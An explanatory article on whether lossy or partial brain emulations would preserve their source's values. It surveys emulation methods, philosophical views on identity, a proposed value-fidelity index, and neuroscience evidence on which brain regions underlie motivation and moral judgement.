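# Whether lossy or partial brain emulations would keep their source's values

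## What is a brain emulation, and how can one be incomplete?

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal mechanisms. Most writers mean a copy of one particular person, the source. Engineers would scan the source's brain in great detail, turn the scan into a model, and run the model so that it remembers, reasons and chooses as the source did. The idea is also called whole brain emulation or mind uploading. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

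Part of the interest in brain emulation comes from AI safety. No one has a dependable method for giving an artificial mind built from scratch aims that people can live with, whereas a copied person would already have human aims. But any real scan or model would leave something out, and the incomplete copy might want different things from its source. Which omissions would matter depends on what goes into a copy.

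### Scanning, modelling, running

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divides brain emulation into three steps. The first is to scan the brain. Technicians preserve it, perhaps after death and by vitrification, which turns tissue into a kind of glass. A machine then cuts the tissue into thin slices, and an array of electron microscopes photographs them, with stains to bring out chemical differences. In the second step, software traces the cells from slice to slice and assembles a three-dimensional network. It then adds a mathematical model to each part of the network, taken from a library of models that describe how different types of cells and connections behave. The third step is to run the result on a sufficiently powerful computer, with a virtual or robotic body.

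Bostrom stresses that engineers can do all this without a theory of how thinking works, as long as they understand the brain's components. Similarly, a technician can duplicate a circuit board without understanding the software that runs on it.

The second step is the hard one, because a model of a neuron needs values, such as the strength of each connection and the time the cell takes to recover after firing, that are difficult to estimate from slices of dead tissue. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey of the field, therefore adds a stage before the scan to record activity in the living brain. The recordings supply firing rates and timings that anatomy cannot, and they later serve as a benchmark for the finished model. This makes it harder to copy a particular person, since both kinds of data should come from the same brain and the anatomical scan destroys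 it. Even in animals, datasets that pair structure with activity in a single individual are exceptionally rare.

### Emulation and simulation

Following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish "emulation" from "simulation", terms that many people use interchangeably. A simulation produces the same outputs as its target, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any mechanism. An emulation does this by implementing the target's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail, so it behaves like the original for the same reasons.

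Their illustration is a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model may reproduce the author's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up, because a diary contains far less information than the brain that wrote it. A true emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The model has the same weakness with the author's wants, because a copy's values matter most in situations that never came up, and the diary doesn't record the author's views on those.

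A new project at Stanford University is an example of simulation. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The data for this "digital twin" come from many brains, and the project's MRI scanner, which measures blood oxygenation and flow, cannot pick out individual neurons.

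The phrase "at a chosen level of biophysical detail" could cover very different models, so Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation", the minimum standard a model must meet to count as an emulation. They grade models on accuracy of wiring, share of neurons included, variety of cell types, capacity for change, detail of each neuron, chemical signalling and time resolution. A model that meets the standard is still only a candidate, and how faithfully it matches the original is measured separately. Their survey sets aside whether a copy would preserve its source's personality.

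### What a copy has to capture

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. A neuron gathers electrical input through its branches and, when the input is strong enough, sends a brief pulse, or spike, down a long fibre to other cells. The fibre meets another neuron at a synapse. There, the spike releases a chemical that crosses a tiny gap and binds to receptors, which are proteins on the receiving cell. The receptors largely determine whether the signal excites or inhibits that cell, and for how long. A connectome is a map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses that join them.

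Two synapses can look much the same but work differently. In *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) point out that an electron microscope image of a synapse may fit many possible responses, and may not even show whether the synapse is active or silent. They want scans that also record which molecules are present and how they are arranged.

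Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and oxytocin, act more broadly, changing the way many neurons respond and learn. They can make the same circuit behave differently from one hour to the next without changing its wiring, and a snapshot of preserved tissue does not show which state the circuit was in.

Brains also change through learning rules, the processes by which activity alters synapses and cells over minutes to years. In one well-studied rule, a synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if the order is reversed. An adult's connectome is partly the product of a lifetime of such changes, but it contains much less information about how activity would change it next.

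Nobody knows how much biological detail a brain emulation must include. Zanichelli and colleagues say that hormones, ion concentrations and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), among other things, may be necessary, and call the question strictly empirical. Bostrom guesses that it would be enough to model individual neurons, their connections, some of their branching structure and perhaps a few variables per synapse, with chemical concentrations modelled coarsely. The physicist Richard Jones, whose objection appears in the notes to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, argues that a working emulation would have to simulate the brain at the level of molecules, and that this makes the project infeasible.

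### Five ways to fall short

A lossy emulation covers the whole brain, but with errors or simplifications. A partial emulation leaves out whole regions, kinds of signal, or processes such as learning. Most existing models are both. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, a plain-language companion to the survey, Schons argues that any viable emulation needs a wiring diagram, certain non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with use. No model yet has all of these.

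Errors can arise during scanning. Tracing software sometimes fuses branches that belong to different cells, or loses a thin branch halfway along, and people have to proofread the result. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues count roughly 16,000 cells in it, of which proofreaders have fully checked 104. Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust report that estimated a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million to image and $7–21 billion to proofread. Better software and labelling have since lowered the expected cost, and Schons now thinks a complete mouse map could be made for about $100 million.

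A flawless map would still need a model of each neuron, and modellers simplify. The common "point neuron" reduces a cell to a single voltage, *V*:

τ d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*_rest) + *R I*

Incoming current *I* pushes the voltage up, in proportion to the membrane's resistance *R*. The voltage leaks back towards its resting level at a speed set by τ, and when it crosses a threshold the cell fires and resets. The equation leaves out the cell's shape and most of its chemistry. More detailed models divide the neuron into compartments or track its ion channels, the pores that carry current through the membrane, but they also simplify. According to Kording and colleagues, specialists modelling a single ganglion cell from the retina typically assume that ion channels are spread evenly over the cell, which is usually false, and that its inputs come through only two types of synapse.

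An emulation can lack whole regions of the brain. A 2025 simulation by Kuriyama and colleagues, cited by Kording and colleagues, covers the entire cortex of a mouse, with 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so the simulation leaves out most of the brain, including everything beneath the cortex. Even a "whole brain" model could lack a region, because Zanichelli and colleagues apply that label to any model with at least 90% of the neurons. The missing neurons could include the entire hypothalamus, an almond-sized structure that helps to regulate hunger, thirst and sexual behaviour.

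Learning rules are easy to leave out because a model still runs without them. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulation with 86 billion neurons, the full human number, on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer. Its synapses do not adapt, because the team judged the biological evidence too thin to set the parameters for plasticity across a whole brain. An emulation with fixed synapses is a frozen emulation. It could draw on what its source had learned but could not learn anything new.

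Finally, modellers can fill in missing data using machine learning, population averages or animal data. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons using an MRI scan of one author's brain. MRI cannot resolve single cells, so the team extrapolated the connections between neurons from the scan. They also cut the number of synapses to an average of 600 per neuron, which Schons puts at a fifth to a tenth of the real figure. The model therefore has a named source, but almost none of its fine wiring is known to be that person's. Other groups let an algorithm choose the missing values, as Lappalainen and colleagues did in 2024 when they tuned a model of the fly's visual system until it could perform a set task.

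These models illustrate the kinds of gap that occur in practice, but none of them has values, so they cannot show how such a gap would affect a person's motives.

### Bostrom's three grades, and the hope for a trustworthy copy

Bostrom sorts emulations by how much of the source they preserve. A high-fidelity emulation has the "full set of knowledge, skills, capacities, and values" of the original brain. A distorted emulation can do most of the same intellectual work, but its dispositions are "significantly non-human in some ways". A generic emulation is more like an infant. It lacks the adult's acquired skills and memories but can learn most of what a normal human can, and it may also be distorted. Bostrom thinks the first emulation will quite likely fall short of high fidelity.

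The safety argument for uploading depends heavily on the grade of emulation. Bostrom sees no reason to expect that an ordinary artificial intelligence would be moved by love, hate or pride, since building in such sentiments would take deliberate and expensive effort. A copied human would have them because the source did. Zanichelli and colleagues list a similar motive for the field, that an AI whose architecture mirrors the brain's might be easier to align with human values. This was also Schons's main reason for taking up the subject, though he has since become less certain, citing the speed of AI development.

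Only a high-fidelity emulation has its source's values by definition. Bostrom's criterion of success is looser. He says the aim is to capture enough of the brain's functional properties for the emulation to perform intellectual work, and that much of the biological detail is irrelevant for this purpose. A team working to this standard could build a distorted emulation and reasonably call it a success because it would write good code and prove theorems, even though its builders might have no idea what it wanted.

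### The state of the field in late 2026

Nobody has emulated even a small animal's brain in full. Complete connectomes exist for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology announced the newest in September, in *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). It covers 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Models based on such maps reproduce a few behaviours, including feeding and grooming in the fly. When videos spread online that appeared to show the new fly map playing computer games, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault replied that "we have not uploaded flies". In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), Mineault explained that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lacked a full loop from sensation to movement.

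Recording neurons' activity lags behind mapping their connections. As of the 2025 survey, no experiment had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The closest covered about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm. Supercomputers can already run as many simplified neurons as a human brain has, so the main shortage is data for setting the models' parameters. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a Seattle research organisation where one of the survey's co-authors works, reported estimates of three to eight years for full fly and zebrafish emulations and a few decades for a human one.

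## What would it mean for a copy to keep the same values?

A high-fidelity emulation, in Bostrom's sense, has its source's values. But "values" can refer to what a person chooses, what motivates them, what they believe on reflection, or how they change their mind. A copy could match its source in some of these respects and not others.

### Choices, feelings, principles and change

Imagine a nurse who chooses each month to give a tenth of her salary to a children's hospital. Her emotional responses include distress when she hears about a sick child. She also has a considered principle, which she can defend, that people who can afford to help strangers ought to do so. Finally, she has dispositions that govern how her values change. A colleague's argument once persuaded her to give more, but flattery has never had much effect on her.

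A copy that kept only the nurse's choice would pay the hospital every month out of habit, and nobody could predict what it would do when a different hospital asked for help. A copy with her feelings but not her principle might give to whichever child it had heard about most recently. A copy with her principle but not her feelings might argue well for charity but never donate. A copy could match the nurse in all these respects on its first day but be easier to flatter, so that after a year of praise from an employer it cared mostly about pleasing the employer. Flattery could not change a frozen emulation for long, but neither could a good argument.

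How much a copy's present choices and dispositions matter depends on what the copy is for. If it does routine work under supervision, making the same choices as its source would now may be enough. If it will hold power for decades, its dispositions matter more than anything it wants at the start.

Ordinary people show some of the same splits. Wu, Chen and Huang (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Values Internalization Scale*, point out that people may rate honesty and helping others as highly important yet often neglect to practise them. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 American adults for two hours each and had them fill in surveys and play five economic games for real money. A language model then predicted each person's responses. It predicted attitudes and personality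 better with the interviews and surveys than with demographic facts alone, but it did no better on the games. The researchers suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how those values turn into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

These models are simulations, so they provide no evidence about copying brains. They do suggest that someone checking a copy's values should not rely on what it professes. A faithful copy would also keep its source's inconsistencies, so a copy of someone who praises honesty but cheats at cards would do both.

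### Having someone's values without being them

Whether a copy has the nurse's values is a separate question from whether it is the nurse. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same conscious states and, presumably, the same values. But the twin would be a different person, because Chalmers would still be alive if someone killed the twin.

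A person's values can also change while they remain the same person. Someone who converts to a religion may come to want very different things, and we still say that the conversion happened to them.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that personal identity may amount to nothing more than psychological continuity. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2019) summarises this view as saying that a future self is the same person as the present one only insofar as their thoughts are highly and intricately correlated. Values contribute to this continuity, but so do memories, habits and plans. If change is gradual enough, a person can remain continuous with a younger self whose values they no longer share.

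Kent is not sure that Parfit's account is complete, and compares identity to fatherhood. Before anyone understood genetics, a man might reasonably have counted as the father if he and the mother both accepted him in that role, with nothing further to discover. Then DNA supplied a further fact that many people care about. A future science of consciousness might likewise supply a further fact about identity, and might imply that an emulation is not its source even if the two function identically. That would matter greatly to someone hoping to survive by uploading, but it would not change how the emulation behaved.

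Chalmers gives arguments for and against the view that a person survives destructive uploading, in which the original brain is destroyed. Against survival, suppose that engineers scan Dave without harming him and run the result, creating DigiDave alongside the original, BioDave. It seems natural to say that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is only a copy, and if so, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. For survival, suppose that engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that work in the same way. After 100 months he is fully artificial, yet he does not seem to have died in any month. Speeding the process up to hours or seconds does not obviously change this. Chalmers leans towards thinking that a person survives destructive uploading, but says he would hesitate before undergoing it.

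Parfit's approach offers a way out of the first argument. He holds that when one person splits into two, neither successor is identical to the original, but the original stands in a special relation, which he calls R, to both. Parfit thinks that R, rather than identity, is what matters. Chalmers suggests that we might call this relation survival.

The two Daves also show that a copy could share all of its source's values and still not be loyal to the source. If Dave wants to live in his house and keep his job, DigiDave will want the same house and job, and there is only one of each. Chalmers thinks people would naturally treat Dave's possessions and friends as BioDave's, which DigiDave might resent. The nurse and her copy would have less reason to quarrel, at least over charity, because both want sick children to recover and neither cares who pays.

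Opinion about identity is divided even among people with a personal stake in it. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who work on biostasis, the preservation of humans in the hope of reviving them later. Of the 46 people invited, 22 replied. They were asked whether a full emulation, done optimally, would be revival with continuity of experience. Sixteen (73%) at least leaned towards yes, including 13 who mostly or fully expected it. Five (23%) at least leaned towards no, including 4 who mostly or fully expected that it would not be, and one was unsure. The sample is tiny and came largely from the speakers at a biostasis conference and their contacts, who have reasons to be optimistic. The question also ruled out partial emulations, so the answers do not apply to them.

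Philosophers are more evenly split on a related case, a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 38% accepted or leaned towards survival and 31% towards death. In a later survey that McKenzie and colleagues cite, the figures were 35.2% for survival and 40.1% for death.

One of the biostasis respondents argued that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would, by definition, stay enthusiastic, while a copy of a doubter would be unhappy to learn that it was an emulation. So if a copy insists that it is still the same person, that is some evidence that it has kept its source's opinions, but very little evidence that it is the source.

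### Which changes make a person seem like someone else

Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway foreman, survived an iron rod passing through the front of his brain, but his character changed so much that his friends called him "no longer Gage". Strohminger and Nichols (2015) begin with his case in a study of which mental changes make a patient seem like a different person. They suspected that moral character matters more to identity than memory, the focus of one long tradition in philosophy.

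The researchers recruited 248 people from online support groups. Most were spouses or partners of the patients they described, and 79% were in daily contact with them. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which can reduce empathy, honesty and concern for social norms, and 114 had Alzheimer's disease. The comparison group was 58 patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mostly affects movement. Respondents rated the patient's symptoms and how much each of 64 traits had changed since the illness began. The analysis used the 15 traits most closely related to morality, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, and the 15 least related, such as humour, curiosity and energy. Respondents also answered four questions about identity, including whether the patient still seemed the same person underneath.

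On that question, where 5 meant "completely", the average answer was 4.22 for ALS, 3.37 for Alzheimer's disease and 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia. Severity does not explain the difference, because respondents rated the damage to everyday functioning about equally in all three groups.

Strohminger and Nichols then estimated the contribution of each kind of change with the others held constant. Moral change had a coefficient of 0.73, so patients who differed by one standard deviation in moral change differed by 0.73 of a standard deviation in how much they seemed to have become someone else. Loss of language had a coefficient of 0.15. Memory loss, depression and change in the non-moral traits had no measurable effect. Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, moral change was the only significant predictor, with a coefficient of 0.56 in the article's text and 0.52 in a table. The coefficient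 for memory loss was 0.28, which was not statistically significant in this smaller group, so memory may still play a modest part.

These results suggest that quizzing a copy about its past, the most obvious check, could be misleading. A copy with perfect recall but less compassion might pass the quiz and still seem like a stranger to its family, while one with gaps in its memory might seem much like its old self. But the study measured relatives' impressions, looking back over an average of eight years since the first symptoms, and didn't test the patients' values directly. A spouse also sees compassion and honesty mostly in the patient's choices and feelings, and could easily miss a change in the patient's considered principles.

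### The 2008 success criteria

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, written for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, lists success criteria for brain emulation in ascending levels. None of the criteria mentions values, so the last column of this table is an interpretation.

| Level | Criterion | What it requires | Bearing on values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some scale, with their properties and interactions | None directly |
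| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain | Raw data |
| 2 | Brain database | A database that combines the scan with the parts list | Raw data |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | Basic activity typical of the species, such as sleep or waking states | Very little |
| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The full range of human behaviour and capacity to learn | Human motives in general, but no particular person's |
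| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity more like the source brain's than any other brain's is | The source's values, at least roughly |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | Ability to fill a role such as a job; at the limit, acquaintances cannot tell copy from source | Outward choices |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experiences of the same kind as the source's | Felt emotions |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | The copy continues the original mind | Identity, which is a separate matter |

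Sandberg and Bostrom do not count levels 1a to 2 as successful emulation. They include levels 6a, 6b and 6c for completeness, but set them aside as poorly understood and hard to test. They say it is not obvious whether an emulation that met levels 4 and 5 would also meet levels 6a to 6c.

Level 5 comes closest to value fidelity, but it only requires the copy to resemble the source more than anyone else does. People differ so much that a copy could meet this standard and still be quite unlike the source. The roadmap also specifies that the emulation should keep most of the source's memories and skills. Judging by Strohminger and Nichols's results, it could do so and still seem like a stranger to the source's family.

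Doing a job, the test at Level 6a, is an even weaker test of whether a copy has kept its source's values. A copy could pass by doing the work well for reasons its source would have despised. The stricter version, in which people who knew the source cannot tell the difference, would reveal more differences in values, but only if those people spent long enough with the copy and saw it in situations where its values mattered.

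### Putting a number on value fidelity

A simple index can make "how close" more precise. Suppose that the source answers a set of questions about values twice before the scan, and the copy answers them afterwards. Let *D*_self be the average difference between the source's two sets of answers, *D*_copy the difference between source and copy, and *D*_other the difference between the source and a random person. Then

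*F* = (*D*_other − *D*_copy) / (*D*_other − *D*_self)

*F* is 1 if the copy is as close to the source as the source's own retest is, 0 if it is only as close as a stranger, and negative if it is further away than a stranger. With invented distances of 1.6 for *D*_other, 0.7 for *D*_copy and 0.4 for *D*_self, *F* = (1.6 − 0.7) / (1.6 − 0.4) = 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75. The copy's distance from the source is therefore three-quarters of the way from the stranger's distance to the retest's. The index is only an illustration, and nobody has applied it to an emulation.

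The retest is needed because people do not answer consistently. *Measuring the Four Higher-Order Values in Schwartz's Theory* reports one-year correlations of 0.65 to 0.69 for four broad groups of values in a large German panel. Wu and colleagues gave 184 people in China a questionnaire about how fully they had made a given value their own, and found correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 after five weeks. They also cite an average of 0.65 for the Schwartz Value Survey, a widely used questionnaire. If people's values were changing quickly, the correlations should be clearly lower after a year than after five weeks. They are similar, so much of the inconsistency may just be noise in the answers. This is only a hint, because the questionnaires and populations differ.

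The invented example assumes more consistent answers than these figures support. If answers follow a bell curve with the same average and spread on both occasions, *D*_self is about √(1 − *r*) times *D*_other, where *r* is the retest correlation. With *r* = 0.65 and *D*_other = 1.6, *D*_self is about 0.95. The 0.4 in the example would need a correlation of about 0.94. With the noisier questionnaire, an error of 0.1 in measuring *D*_copy would also shift *F* more, by about 0.15 compared with 0.08 in the example.

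Researchers who build digital twins, models that predict one person's answers, often report a plain ratio instead. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that one set of twins reached 71.7% accuracy, or about 87.7% of the human retest benchmark. The benchmark comes from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), whose participants matched their own earlier answers with 81.72% accuracy across 17 tasks. But a model can score well on a plain ratio without any information about the person. In Park and colleagues' attitude survey, always guessing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, which is 75% of the participants' own consistency.

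The index allows for this. Applied to Park and colleagues' figures, with the most common or average answer in place of a random person, it gives:

| Measure | Source's own retest | Common or average answer | Simulation | *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes (share of answers that differ) | 20.5% | 40.7% | 27.2% | 0.67 |
| Personality (average error, 1–5 scale) | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Paid games (average error, 0–1 scale) | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.29 | −0.14 |

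The same simulations score 0.67 on people's stated beliefs and below zero on their behavior in games played with real money. A single figure that pooled choices, feelings and principles would hide the failure on the games, so it would be better to calculate *F* separately for each. The dispositions that govern how values change are harder to score, because this requires following the source and the copy through similar experiences, which is impossible if the scan destroys the source.

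A good score on one measure can mislead. Park and colleagues also trained a model on other participants' choices in the games. Its average error was only 0.24, which gives an *F* of 0.57, but only because it predicted nearly the same choice for everyone. For this reason, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) includes both average accuracy and the correlation between people's answers and their twins', which is low if the twins fail to capture how individuals differ.

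An average can also hide a single disastrous error. Suppose the questionnaire covers ten values, each on a scale from −5 (strongly against) to +5 (strongly in favour). One copy of the nurse is off by 0.7 on every value. Another matches her exactly on nine, but scores −3 on sparing others from suffering, where she scores +4. The total error is 7 points in both cases, so *D*_copy is 0.7 and *F* is 0.75 for each, even though the second copy would like to see people suffer. Anyone deciding whether to trust a copy would therefore need to know the largest single error as well as the average.

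## Which brain regions must be copied for motivation to survive?

Leaving a single region out of an emulation could greatly change its values. Most of what neuroscientists know about which regions matter for motivation comes from switching cells on or off in animals and from studying people with localised brain damage. This evidence comes from living brains, so it can suggest how a missing region would affect an emulation but cannot demonstrate it.

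### Wanting, fearing and caring

Hunger can start in the hypothalamus. Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson (2011) used light to activate one type of hypothalamic neuron in well-fed mice, and the mice began eating voraciously within minutes, without training. The hypothalamus also contributes to caring for young. Male mice that have never mated often attack pups. When Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) activated a group of neurons in the preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, these males stopped attacking the pups and groomed them. Destroying the same neurons impaired parenting in both sexes.

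The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, produces some of the simplest likes and dislikes. Grill and Norgren (1978) cut the connections between rats' brainstems and everything above them. The rats still swallowed food placed in their mouths when they were hungry and rejected it when they were full. But they did not learn to avoid a taste that had preceded illness, which normal rats do easily.

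The basal ganglia, clusters of neurons deep in each hemisphere, help turn a want into an action. Bhatia and Marsden (1994) pooled reports on 240 patients with damage there. The most common behavioural change, in 13% of patients, was abulia, a loss of initiative, spontaneous thought and emotional response. Among patients with damage to the caudate nucleus, 28% had abulia. The caudate is part of the striatum, the main entry point for signals into the basal ganglia.

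The amygdala, a small structure in each temporal lobe, helps people recognise danger. A woman known as SM has a rare disease that destroyed both of hers. Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues (2011) showed her live snakes and spiders and took her to a haunted house, and she reported no fear. Two years later, Feinstein and colleagues had SM and two other patients with similar damage inhale carbon dioxide, which feels like suffocation. All three panicked. So the amygdala seems to be needed for fear of things in the outside world, but other regions can produce fear without it.

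The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the underside and inner surface of the frontal lobes, brings emotion into decisions. Healthy people who sweat more in response to a moral dilemma are less likely to approve of harming one person for the greater good. Patients with damage to this region lack this sweat response before they endorse harm, according to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*.

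### Byrnes's steering circuits

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, fits these regions into a single theory in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, which he last revised in 2026. He thinks more than 90% of the brain by volume "learns from scratch", meaning its outputs are useless early in life and improve only through experience. This part includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains evolved rules encoded in the genome. These are the steering circuits, and one of their main jobs is to send rewards and other training signals to the parts that learn.

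The steering circuits need their own sensory input. For example, a mouse runs from an expanding dark shape overhead, which might be a hawk. The genome can wire this reaction to the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that also receives signals from the eyes. It cannot wire it to the visual cortex, because no one can predict which cortical neurons will come to represent dark shapes. Similarly, a rule in the brainstem cannot refer to debt or popularity, because only the cortex learns these concepts. Byrnes thinks a person's explicit goals come from a long interaction between innate rewards and learned concepts. In his deliberately oversimplified example, a squirrel's cortex and a human's run similar learning algorithms, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the human's rewards social status.

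Copying the cortical algorithm alone would therefore not copy human motives. Byrnes accepts that a general intelligence might need a few innate drives, such as curiosity, but does not think it needs the instincts behind compassion, guilt and fairness. High-functioning sociopaths lack some of these instincts and can still plan, do science and answer questions about ethics correctly. Developers who reverse-engineered the cortex could therefore leave out the social instincts and reward whatever they chose, such as a rising bank balance. He expects the result to have "radically alien motivation systems".

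Jeff Hawkins, who also studies the cortex with a view to building AI, argues that the neocortex has no goals of its own, so a machine modelled on it would not be dangerous. Byrnes agrees about the cortex but replies that nobody plans to build one and leave it inert. Likewise, if a copied cortex did nothing without its steering circuits, a team that wanted it to do work would have to supply some other source of motivation, and the copy's aims would depend on what the team chose.

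Some independent evidence supports the division. Panksepp and colleagues (1994) found that rats whose cortex was removed soon after birth still played, though they pinned their partners less often. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026) draws on recent cell atlases, which show that neuron types are most varied in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, even though the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons. We would expect this if the cortex repeats a general-purpose learning circuit and the deep structures contain many specialised ones. But this is still an inference from anatomy, because a count of cell types does not show what the cells do.

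Many neuroscientists would dispute such a clean division. Pessoa (2008) argues that complex behaviour depends on changing combinations of brain areas, none of which is purely emotional or cognitive. The steering circuits also learn. Remedios and colleagues (2017) recorded from a part of the hypothalamus that controls mating and aggression in male mice. In inexperienced males, the sight and smell of males and females activated overlapping groups of neurons, which separated only after social experience. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, which gives an account similar to Byrnes's, describes the steering structures as "relatively static" but with some plasticity. Byrnes distances his theory from the discredited "triune brain" model, in which a reptilian core sits beneath newer layers, and notes that the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of the cortex.

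If motivation depends on many regions acting together, or if the hypothalamus stores part of what a person has learned, an emulation must copy more of the brain accurately to preserve motivation.

### Why the cortex might come first

The distinction between regions matters mainly if engineers copy some better than others. A comment on Dom Polsinelli's LessWrong post *Straightforward Steps to Marginally Improve Odds of Whole Brain Emulation* (2025) gives two reasons to expect this. The cortex is relatively uniform, so a model of one patch should help considerably in modelling the next. It is also easier to check whether a model solves problems than whether it feels angry at the right times. The commenter concludes that the safety argument for uploading would not apply to a working cortex without the steering systems.

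The comment links to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's essay *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), which makes a similar point. He says the structures beneath the cortex are "especially value-laden" and more varied than the cortex, so modelling them accurately would take much more scientific work.

Mammalian research so far fits this prediction. The 2025 simulation of a mouse's cortex left out the regions beneath it, and Schons cites a column of 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex as an example of what mouse models cover. But the researchers had scientific reasons to study the cortex, and none of them was trying to copy an individual. Teams have mapped the whole nervous system in flies and worms.

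A machine that can image the cortex can also image the human hypothalamus, which occupies about four cubic centimetres, or roughly 0.3% of the brain. The difficulty is in modelling it, because each type of cell needs its own model. A study of RNA from about 4 million mouse neurons, mentioned in the thread beneath Polsinelli's post, found a few thousand neuron types. Deep structures have the greatest variety, so a library of cell models could be nearly complete for the cortex and still have large gaps for the hypothalamus.

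How much this matters depends on how the team works. A group that tested every cell model against recordings from real cells would notice the gaps. One that used Bostrom's looser criterion might not, and would have a commercial reason to stop early. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026) predicts that projects are much more likely to stall at something functional but far from human than to reach a whole person. Nobody has yet come close enough to a human emulation to test this prediction.

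### What people with brain damage can tell us

*Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) reports the best-known experiment on values after brain damage. Six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides, 12 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people judged 50 short scenarios. The ventromedial patients answered like everyone else when the scenario had no moral content or the harm was indirect. They were more likely than either comparison group to approve of a direct, emotionally repellent harm that brought a greater benefit, such as smothering a baby to keep a group of people from being found and killed. When the harm served only a selfish purpose, they rejected it as the others did.

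So the damage seems to have shifted one kind of judgement and spared the rest. Other groups have found a similar shift in patients with frontal head injuries and with frontotemporal dementia, according to *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*. Frontotemporal dementia also made patients seem most like strangers to their families in Strohminger and Nichols's study. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that patients with ventromedial damage judge mostly by results and too little by intentions, so they misjudge accidents and failed attempts to do harm.

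The same patients can also react too strongly, so a loss of emotion alone does not seem to explain all this. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. Ventromedial patients reject unfair offers more often than other people do, even though this costs them money. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that the game involves real gains and losses, whereas in the dilemmas people only judge what someone ought to do. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, say the region's precise function is still underspecified.

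Damage to the hippocampus, a region known mainly for memory, can also change moral judgement. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* that patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides were less willing than healthy people to approve of harming one person to save several. The patients also showed more emotional arousal during the task. An emulation with a poorly copied hippocampus might therefore differ from its source in moral judgement as well as memory.

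Brain damage can change how people behave much more than it changes their answers to moral dilemmas. Eslinger and Damasio (1985) described EVR, a successful accountant who lost much of his ventromedial cortex when surgeons removed a tumour. His measured intelligence remained superior, but he went bankrupt, could not hold a job and divorced twice. Burns and Swerdlow (2003) reported on a 40-year-old man who developed a sexual interest in children while a tumour was growing in the same part of the brain. He knew that his behaviour was wrong. The urges disappeared when surgeons removed the tumour and came back when it regrew. An interview about right and wrong would probably not have revealed what had changed in either man.

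These cases have serious limits as evidence. The samples are tiny, and doctors write up patients whose behaviour is striking, so the literature under-represents people with similar damage who changed very little. Researchers rarely have a test of a patient's values from before the injury. Strokes and tumours cross anatomical boundaries and damage fibres passing through to other regions. Byrnes worries most about omitting the whole hypothalamus and brainstem, but there is almost no human evidence about this because nobody survives losing them.

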